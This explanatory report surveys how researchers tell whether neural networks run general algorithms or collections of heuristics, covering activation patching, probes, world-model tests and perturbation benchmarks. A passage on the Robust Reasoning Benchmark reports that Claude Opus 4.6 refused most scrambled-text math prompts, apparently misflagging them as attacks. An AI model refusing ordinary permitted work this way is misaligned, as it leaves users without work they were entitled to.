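# Telling whether a neural network runs a general algorithm or a set of heuristics, and what the answer means for reliability

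## What separates a general algorithm from a heuristic ensemble

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's answers match the wanted ones. Because training depends only on the answers, a network that adds correctly might reach them in different ways. It might use one procedure that works for any pair of numbers, combine many narrow rules that each help with only some sums, or have memorized the sums. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, have spent years trying to tell these possibilities apart, mostly on small, well-defined tasks such as arithmetic and board games.

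### How a transformer gets from a prompt to an answer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains in detail how transformers work, and a shorter explanation follows here.

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama 3 8B, a language model, treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, which makes it convenient for studying arithmetic.) The transformer converts each token into a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which serves as a running internal state for that position in the text. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. An early layer's contribution therefore stays available to every later layer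 unless a later component cancels it by adding the opposite numbers.

Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. For example, when the network processes the "=" in "47 + 26 =", a head can copy information from the position of 47. The neurons, which together form a multilayer perceptron (MLP), work on a single position. Each neuron measures how well the current state matches some pattern and, if the match is strong enough, adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of the match, to the state. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One neuron can slightly raise the score of "73" while another slightly raises that of "63", so the answer depends on the total scores.

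*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a transformer to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel, representing a layer, reads the notes on a common table, which represents the internal state, and adds its own. There is no foreman, yet the jury has to return a single verdict on the last day. The jurors could follow one plan throughout or each write down a hunch, and a transformer's design likewise permits both a general algorithm and a set of heuristics.

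### Tools for looking inside

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. One way to find it is activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with the corresponding part from another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran a model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and recorded each component's output. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", swapped in the recorded output of a single component, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 toward 38. A large shift means the answer depends on that component. Repeating this for every component at every position shows which ones matter for the task.

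In ablation, a blunter method, the researcher switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and sees what stops working. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher instead switches off everything else and measures the share of the full network's performance that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as (C − E) / (N − E), where C is the score of the correct answer, relative to the highest score, when only the circuit is working, N is the same quantity for the whole network, and E is the same quantity when averages replace every component. A value near 1 means that the circuit alone preserves nearly all of the network's performance. Their circuits averaged 0.96 for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B.

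A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations, such as the sum of two numbers in the prompt. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so careful researchers pair probes with patching or ablation.

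In-distribution inputs resemble the network's training or test data, and off-distribution inputs do not. For a network trained and tested only on two-digit sums, 47 + 26 is in-distribution even if that exact sum never appeared in training, while 4,713 + 2,688 is off-distribution.

### Lookup table, heuristic ensemble, general algorithm

A lookup table stores answers to individual inputs, with no rule connecting them. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, "Blockhead", which passes for intelligent because it holds an enormous list of inputs and matching outputs. A lookup table can't answer an input it doesn't contain.

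A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a narrow pattern in the input and favors certain answers. It is right on only part of the domain, the set of inputs a claim covers. In a heuristic ensemble, many overlapping heuristics vote by adding to the scores of candidate answers, and the summed votes produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a phrase that has stuck. They start from neurons and ask what pattern each one responds to; one neuron becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) starts from the task instead. For a comparison of 900 grams with 2 kilograms, one can write down in advance a rule that uses only the numbers, a rule that uses only the units, and the correct rule, and then check which best predicts the model's behavior.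 The paper also notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

A general algorithm is one procedure, describable in a fixed number of steps or rules, that gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain.

A single network can pass from one of these conditions to another. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. Its task was to output 1 if a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. It was trained on every string up to length 10. At each stage of training, the researchers mapped the network's internal states, with arrows showing which state followed which when the next symbol came in. The map first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string,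 which amounts to a lookup table. Just as the training error reached zero, branches began to merge. They kept merging until a finite set of states remained, with every arrow leading back into the set. At that moment, the network began to answer correctly on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000.

Nothing in training rewarded success on long strings, so the merging needs an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe propose that when two nearby states require the same outputs, moving them together is often the fastest way to reduce the error. Their data fit this explanation well, since all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output. The network therefore lost no distinction that the task needed.

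Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar transition in a transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 (addition that starts again from zero at 113, as a clock does at 12). The full addition table has 12,769 entries. The network first memorized the entries in its training set and did badly on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen entries rose to nearly 100 percent, and a compact circuit had replaced the stored answers.

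Parity is unusual, though, because changing any one symbol always flips the answer, so no part of a string gives any hint about the whole. Heuristics therefore have no partial information to use, whereas in addition they do.

### A worked example: 47 + 26

Suppose one heuristic responds to the rough size of the two numbers being added and raises the score of every answer from 68 to 77. Another responds only to their last digits, 7 and 6, and raises the score of every number that ends in 3. Neither heuristic computes the sum, but 73 is the only number that gets both boosts, so it gets the highest score.

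Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so the pair is exact as long as the range includes the true sum and spans at most ten numbers. If the range widens to 62–77, it holds sixteen numbers, and some last digits occur twice. Both 63 and 73 end in 3, so their scores tie, and a sum of 73 would come out right only half the time. The last digits 8, 9, 0 and 1 still occur only once, so a sum of 70 would always come out right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a real pair of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gets 36 + 59 by combining "somewhere near 92" with "ends in 5".

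When the range is narrow, two crude rules are exactly as accurate as the addition method children learn at school. So the question of whether a network adds by heuristics or by an algorithm is incomplete until the domain is specified, such as sums below 100, sums of any two single-token numbers, or sums of any length.

The school method resolves the same ambiguity by using a carry. The tens add up to 60, and the ones can add anything from 0 to 18, so the sum lies between 60 and 78. The last digit is 3, which again leaves 63 and 73. Because 7 + 6 is more than ten, the method carries a one to the tens column, and the answer is 73. The carry is a small extra computation that is the same in every column and works for numbers of any length.

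### Three marks of an algorithm

The most important mark of a general algorithm is that one short description covers inputs of every size. The idea comes from complexity theory, and a commenter raised it under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong about a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In complexity theory, a circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations that accepts inputs of only one size, so adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one per length. If these circuits could differ arbitrarily, each could have the answers for its own size built in, and the word "algorithm" would lose its meaning. Theorists therefore require uniformity, which means that a single program must be able to generate every circuit in the family. The commenter accordingly describes an algorithm as "a finite description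 of a fast parallel circuit for every size".

Inspecting neurons one by one may not show whether a network runs an algorithm. Each element of a standard parallel adder performs a trivial logical operation, so examining the elements separately would not reveal the algorithm. Similarly, a long list of neurons that each perform a trivial local check might be a heuristic ensemble or an algorithm laid out in parallel. It is an algorithm if a short rule generates the list.

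Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, define a formal criterion based on size. A transformer has "captured" a task if it extrapolates to arbitrary task sizes with controllable error and the number of samples it needs to adapt grows only logarithmically. In experiments that increased task size by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 300), they saw both capture and failure to capture. Their theory covers idealized transformers of infinite width and predicts a bias against procedures that need a lot of computation, which is consistent with the successes on simpler tasks such as sorting and string matching. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) goes further, reporting a trained system that exactly recovers a universal interpreter (a program that can run any other program), with proofs of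 correctness for inputs of unlimited length and runs of unlimited duration. Almost no network in use has such a proof, so in practice the evidence that a network works at any size is extrapolation over a finite range.

Another mark of a general algorithm is that the network computes intermediate results and reuses them, such as the carry or the running odd-or-even state in the parity network. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small example in transformers, the induction head, which completes repeated phrases. If "Michael Jordan" has occurred earlier in a text and "Michael" turns up again, the circuit predicts "Jordan". One attention head labels each token with the token that came before it, so "Jordan" gets the label "after Michael". A head in a later layer then searches for a token whose label matches the current word, and copies that token. This account is testable because changing the label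 by patching should change the prediction. A lookup table has no intermediate result to patch.

The induction head also shows the remaining mark of a general algorithm, which is that the same parts handle every input. The two heads that complete "Michael Jordan" also complete "Harry Potter" and repeated strings of random tokens. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) defines this property mathematically as the consistency of a model's circuit across the subtasks of a task, and finds in three case studies that stable circuits are associated with better generalization, including to longer inputs. Three case studies are limited evidence, but the result is what one would expect if a network that uses different parts for different kinds of input is relying on a set of heuristics.

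All of these marks come in degrees, and a network can show some without the others. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) analyzes a one-layer transformer that adds numbers with a fixed number of digits. The network handles each digit in a separate stream, and each stream follows a rule, but the algorithm differs for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes an addition module that computes only remainders, such as 6 + 8 modulo 2, 5 and 10, in parallel. Each remainder alone fits many different sums, yet a single line of arithmetic describes the whole module.

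A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop within a single pass, so a component can't take its own finished output as its next input. Another commenter on the Othello post noted that this rules out some designs a programmer would find natural. When a network doesn't use its intermediate results, the reason may be its architecture rather than a failure to learn the rule.

Finding a heuristic inside a network therefore doesn't show that the whole computation is unreliable. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding that a computation must be unreliable because one of the rules contributing to it would be unreliable alone. In the example of 47 + 26, the rule about last digits can't give the answer by itself, but it is an essential part of the pair of rules that does.

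### The hypothesis that heuristics are all there is

Some people doubt that there is a contrast to draw. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an October 2024 LessWrong post, defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from its training data, such as an if-then rule, a lookup or a bit of arithmetic. It claims that everything a network computes can be usefully modeled as a bag of these heuristics, with later layers building on the outputs of earlier ones. Even search and planning would consist of heuristics, and networks would generalize by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. The post adds, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and how to combine them would be enough to reach human-level AI and go beyond it.

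The post's definition covers almost anything, including the ideal solution to the parity task. That solution has two states, even and odd, and two rules for each: a 1 switches to the other state, and a 0 changes nothing. Each rule is local, simple and readable, so the definition counts the solution as a bag of four heuristics, even though it is also an algorithm that works for strings of any length. A hypothesis that fits both descriptions can't predict whether a network will fail on a string of length 10,000, as we would want it to.

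The post concedes most of this. It says that "basically anything" can be decomposed into heuristics if the bag is infinite, and that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. It defends the hypothesis by pointing to one claim that could prove false, that people will be able to understand the decompositions. But that claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a processor with billions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is simple. The post also warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures, so the published evidence probably leans toward simple heuristics.

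The heuristic-ensemble hypothesis makes predictions only once we limit what counts as a heuristic and how heuristics may combine. We could cap how many other heuristics each one takes input from, or require that each be wrong on much of the domain when used alone. The most informative limit is probably on how the number of rules grows with the domain. If a network needs more and more separate rules as the domain expands, it will eventually run out of them, and we can test for the point where that happens. There would be no such point if four rules were enough for every length.

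### Equal scores now, different answers later

Imagine two networks that both answer every two-digit addition correctly. One has a range heuristic that stays ten numbers wide for sums of any size, while the other's range widens once sums pass 200. Two-digit numbers never add up to more than 198, so even testing every two-digit pair would not distinguish the networks. On 347 + 426, the first network gives 773, while the second network's heuristics support both 763 and 773.

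More examples of the same kind don't help distinguish a general algorithm from a heuristic ensemble. *Differentiable Exact Learning* draws on a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold to argue that a learner who sees only inputs and their correct outputs can't, in general, identify every computable function, even if the learner can choose the inputs. Someone who tests a network only through its inputs and outputs is in much the same position.

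The problem also occurs in real networks. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but attention heads were using actors' names, which happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in the data, to influence the classification before the network had fully processed the review. Replacing one name with another often changed the result.

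Queloz and Beckmann ask how a doctor should judge a surprising diagnosis that a model proposes for a puzzling patient, given that the model scores 95 percent on a medical diagnosis benchmark. The doctor could look up how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, which the doctor doesn't yet know.

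## Choosing test inputs on which the candidate rules disagree

Testing a network without examining its internals can distinguish between two explanations of its answers if the explanations predict different answers on the test inputs. The tester writes down the rules the network might be following, works out the answer each rule gives, and tests the network on inputs where those answers differ.

Suppose a network learned from shop prices to pick the larger of two decimal numbers. It might compare the digits from left to right, which is correct. Or it might compare the parts before the point and, if those are equal, compare the parts after the point as if they were whole numbers. Both rules pick 9.62 over 9.35. They agree on every pair of prices because prices have two digits after the point, so testing the network on more prices wouldn't show which rule it follows. The rules disagree on 9.9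 and 9.11, where the correct rule picks 9.9 and the other picks 9.11 because 11 is more than 9. Twenty pairs like this would show which of the two rules the network follows, since a network that guessed would get all twenty right about once in a million tries.

### Why a high score on held-out data settles little

Researchers usually test a network on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. These normally come from the same distribution as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training works on them too. Inputs on which two rules disagree may be very rare in such data, if there are any. If the rules disagree on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such input.

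*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes popular language-processing datasets in which the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Models could predict the right answer from only one of the two sentences, so a model that ignored the other could look competent on held-out data. To expose such a model, a tester can keep the sentence it relies on and replace the other with one that changes the answer.

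The same case suggests that training a second model on only part of the input is an easy way to find candidate rules. If that model scores well, the missing part was unnecessary, and "ignores the missing part" becomes a candidate. But as Lee and colleagues point out, people often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition. Choosing inputs on which the candidate rules disagree can only separate rules that somebody has thought of.

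### What a finite record leaves open

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke described an odd operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both addition and quus. Testing larger numbers doesn't settle which rule they are following, because another version of quus always departs from addition just beyond the largest number tested. A network that adds correctly only up to the length of its training examples computes something very like quus.

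Ned Block's lookup-table machine raises a related problem, since its list can hold every question that a tester will have time to ask.

If a network makes no mistakes on n randomly drawn inputs, we can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on inputs drawn the same way is below 3/n. After 3,000 correct sums, for example, the bound is one in a thousand. But the bound holds only for inputs drawn that way, and someone who draws only numbers below 57 will never see quus differ from addition.

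A better reply, at least to Block, is that a real network has limited storage, whereas his machine's list can be any length. There are 1,000 whole numbers with up to three digits, so a table of their sums needs 1,000 × 1,000 entries, or a million. A large network could easily hold that. A table for numbers with up to 20 digits needs 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so even at one bit per entry it could cover fewer than one pair in 10²⁶. If such a network gets a handful of random 20-digit sums right without a calculator, it isn't looking the answers up in a table.

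The network might still be using a heuristic ensemble, because narrow rules, unlike a table's entries, can be combined. For example, an ensemble could work out each digit of the answer from its own column and the three columns to the right. It would get a digit wrong only when those three columns each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right, because that carry should travel through all three. With random digits, this happens at any given column about once in 2,000 sums, so the ensemble gets more than 99 percent of random 20-digit sums right. But it gives 90,000 for 55,555 + 44,445, when the correct answer is 100,000.

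Random sums rule out the table, and sums in which many columns total nine rule out this particular ensemble. Ruling out an ensemble that looked at six columns would require longer runs of columns that total nine.

### Whether a network keeps track of the state it is in

For tasks that unfold step by step, the candidate rules are different ways the network might keep track of the current situation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for tasks with a finite number of situations, called states, and fixed rules for moving between them. In a taxi ride, the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and in Othello it is the position on the board. Different histories can lead to the same state, and the moves possible from then on depend only on that state.

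The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. That sequence may be long, but the usual check of whether a network has learned a game's rules covers only its next move.

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can fail to reveal whether the model tracks the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with room is a legal move. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. In a smaller example, two different boards allow the same next moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them, although one sequence of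 four moves does.

The compression test checks whether the network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one history, then checks whether the network also accepts each of them after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 percent. A single mismatch counts as a failure.

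The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, so some continuations are possible after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network correctly accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Of the continuations that the network accepts after only one history, precision is the share that are in fact possible after only that history.

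For the taxi task, Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on lists of turns such as "north, east, east". One transformer saw the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another saw shortest routes with simulated traffic, and another saw random walks through the city. By ordinary measures they all did very well. Almost 100 percent of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90 percent of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of endpoints. The new tests gave different results, both for these networks and for two Othello networks that other researchers had trained:

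| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect network would score 1.00 throughout. The compression score can depend on how long the continuations are. The random-walk network scores 100 percent when the researchers look one turn ahead but 50 percent when they look at whole continuations.

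The compression test is strict, and its scores are easy to misread. A single mismatch in 30 samples counts as a failure, so a network that mishandled about 2 percent of continuations, spread evenly over the states, would score roughly 0.5. The random-walk network may therefore have a mostly correct map with scattered mistakes. By the same arithmetic, the shortest-route network has an error rate of about 7 percent, which also seems modest.

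Vafa and colleagues let each network choose a route turn by turn, but sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, provided the destination could still be reached. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 66 percent. It fell to 6 percent when the chance was 10 percent, and to zero when it was 50 percent. The training routes for this network averaged around 40 turns, so if the test routes were similar, about two in three would have had no detours at the 1 percent setting. That is close to the share that stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk network still produced 93 percent valid routes when half of its turns were detours.

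The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The Othello networks make the cleanest comparison because they play the same game but were trained on different sets of games. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5 percent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 percent for the network trained on synthetic games. Good players avoid most positions, so a network trained on their games makes few training errors if it relies on rules that work only in the positions they reach. The same rules would cause more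 errors in training on synthetic games, which include positions that good players avoid.

Passing this test shows that a network keeps track of the state, but not how. Researchers who looked inside an Othello transformer still described what they found as a bag of heuristics.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it treated them consistently only 21 percent of the time. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 110B, reached 53 percent, and no model's recall on the distinction test exceeded 60 percent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. When testing a newer model, it is still worth checking whether it handles the puzzle's intermediate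 states consistently, because GPT-4 solved the puzzle without doing so.

### Watching what a network extrapolates from

The tests above examine a network on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead examine how it learns something new. A small set of examples never determines a rule completely, so a network has to fill the gaps somehow, and the way it fills them shows what structure it starts from. They call their method an inductive bias probe. (It isn't a probe in this report's usual sense, because it reads nothing from the activations.)

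In the simplest version, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 histories, each paired with the label of the state it leads to, and then look at its predictions for other histories. They repeat this with 100 different labelings. If the network bases its predictions on the state, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same prediction each time, and histories that lead to different states should often get different ones.

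Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' positions, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions account for all of the variation). A network could achieve this by using Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

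To find out, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force, but its predictions were poor. The researchers ran symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on piecemeal heuristics.

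They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were strong reasoning models in mid-2025. Each model was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of these predictions were poor too, although the test covered only five solar systems.

The Othello results suggest that a network might instead start from only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. Networks trained on that task tended to treat two different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

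Still, the pretrained Othello transformer had learned a lot about the board. After further training, it could tell which color held more squares with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer trained from scratch. A network can therefore do poorly on the inductive bias probe even when it has the relevant knowledge, because it doesn't use that knowledge when it has little other information.

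The planetary result also has a rival explanation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighboring tokens meant neighboring places. A simple probe could recover positions from the trained network's token representations with an R² of only 0.86, and a network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

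Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With only the last two, their activations encoded the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, their activations encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces, so Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted more accurately.

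So a network that fails a test for Newton's law may still be running a general algorithm. Fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing along it is one compact procedure that works for every undisturbed orbit. By this report's definition, it is a general algorithm on that domain, yet it would fail the test. Adding a second heavy planet could separate ellipse fitting from Newton's law, because the planet's pull would bend the orbit away from an ellipse. Liu and colleagues didn't show that the original transformer fitted ellipses, and their probes show what the activations contain rather than what the network uses. But their result illustrates why a failed test rules out only the candidate tested, and why concluding that a network runs heuristics requires ruling out other algorithms too.

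### Changing the wording, the numbers or the rules

For language models, nobody has a complete list of states to test against. Researchers usually change a problem in a way that shouldn't affect a general procedure's accuracy, then check whether the model's score drops.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks and altered an assumption in each, for example by swapping the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, or by using a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero. In the arithmetic task, the models had to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In the paper's example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. GPT-4 got more than 95 percent of base-10 sums right and fewer than 20 percent in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*.

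A model might fail because it misunderstands the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question for each task, such as which number comes next in base 9. Across the 11 tasks, the models mostly did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the usual ones. The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that don't transfer.

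That conclusion is fair, but it is about transfer. A pocket calculator with base 10 built into its circuits would fail the base-9 test completely, yet it runs an exact algorithm for ordinary sums. Failing in base 9 rules out a procedure that takes the base as an adjustable setting, but doesn't show that the model uses heuristics to add in base 10.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. For GPT-4o the drop was negligible. They also tested adding a relevant-sounding clause that didn't affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65 percent. In one such problem, described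 in CircleID's *Apple's New Benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, Highlights AI Reasoning Flaws*, models had to work out how many kiwis someone picked over three days. The problem included the detail that some kiwis were smaller, and models subtracted those. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

Later work has weakened the evidence from changed numbers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. After accounting for the dependence between variants of the same question, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in four of those eight.

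Two explanations predicted the same drop: the model remembered the published problem, or it was bad at arithmetic with larger numbers. To separate them, Długosz and colleagues had the models write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the arithmetic. The drop disappeared for phi-2, which suggests that arithmetic had caused it. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the original style of prompt, and the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. They present these explanations as hypotheses because they observed only the models' behavior, not their internal workings.

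The irrelevant clause introduces confounds. It makes the problem longer, and a careful reader might think the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for length by adding harmless filler clauses. The filler lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they reasoned in writing first, so length alone can't explain a large drop.

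### How models from 2026 do

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways. They reversed the words, interleaved two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to undo the disguise where necessary. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Some smaller open models lost about half their accuracy and scored zero on a few disguises.

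Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, but that drop is not clear evidence that the model depends on familiar wording. Golikov and colleagues read the answers and found that Claude had refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. They suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. A refusal is no evidence about how a model does mathematics, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

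The direction of the text also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent when a problem ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, and 65 percent when the same text ran up and down the columns. Because the problem hadn't changed, the loss must come from decoding the text, or from the effort that decoding takes away from solving it.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of changes, each at several strengths, to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models largely cope with new formats and wording, but they do far worse when a question has an impossible premise and they should decline to answer. Two candidate rules that behave identically on ordinary word problems disagree on such questions. A model that checks whether a problem makes sense will object, while one that looks for a plausible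 way to combine the numbers will return a number.

Rewording problems no longer exposes much weakness in the best models, and the older drops in accuracy are a poor guide to them. Their success is limited evidence about mechanism, partly because these models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A test of the final answer therefore evaluates the written procedure and the network that produces each word together. A model could write out the school method for addition without error, column by column, while its network uses heuristics to add each pair of digits.

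### What a pass and a fail rule out

The entries below assume that the tester has excluded refusals, misunderstood instructions and the use of outside tools. A result "rules out" a method if it shows that the network does not use that method alone on the inputs tested. The network may still combine it with others.

| Test | A pass rules out | A fail rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out questions | A table of the training examples | A reliable algorithm for that kind of question |
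| Inputs on which two named rules disagree | The rule that predicts a different answer | The rule that predicts the correct answer |
| Random inputs from a domain too large to store, such as 20-digit sums | Any lookup table | An exact algorithm for the whole domain |
| Different histories, same state | Rules that depend on how the state came about | A consistent record of the state |
| Different histories, different states | Rules that look only at which next moves are legal | A complete record of the state |
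| Forced detours | Rules that work only on familiar routes | A map or board record that holds up off those routes |
| Fine-tuning on small new tasks | Knowledge that is usable only in the original task | The proposed structure as the network's starting point, though not other structures |
| New names or numbers, equally difficult | Recall of the published problem | A procedure that works for any names or numbers |
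| A changed rule, such as base 9 | A procedure with the usual rule built in | A procedure that takes the rule as a setting, though not an exact algorithm for the usual rule |
| Disguised text with instructions for decoding it | Dependence on familiar wording | Reliable decoding and solving together, though not a sound method for the undisguised problem |
| Questions with an impossible premise | Combining the given numbers without checking the premise | A procedure that reliably checks the premise |

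## What the pattern of errors reveals

An accuracy score counts all wrong answers the same, but different methods produce different errors. If a network outputs 63 for 47 + 26 instead of 73, it has probably dropped the carry. If it outputs 496, it has shifted 47 one place to the left, since 470 + 26 = 496. Neither mistake explains an output of 75, but a preference for common numbers might, because 75 is rounder than 73.

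### Where frontier models go wrong in long sums

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested how well six language models could add two numbers when they wrote only the answer. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Each model did 10,000 sums, with 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made errors at 20 digits. However, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

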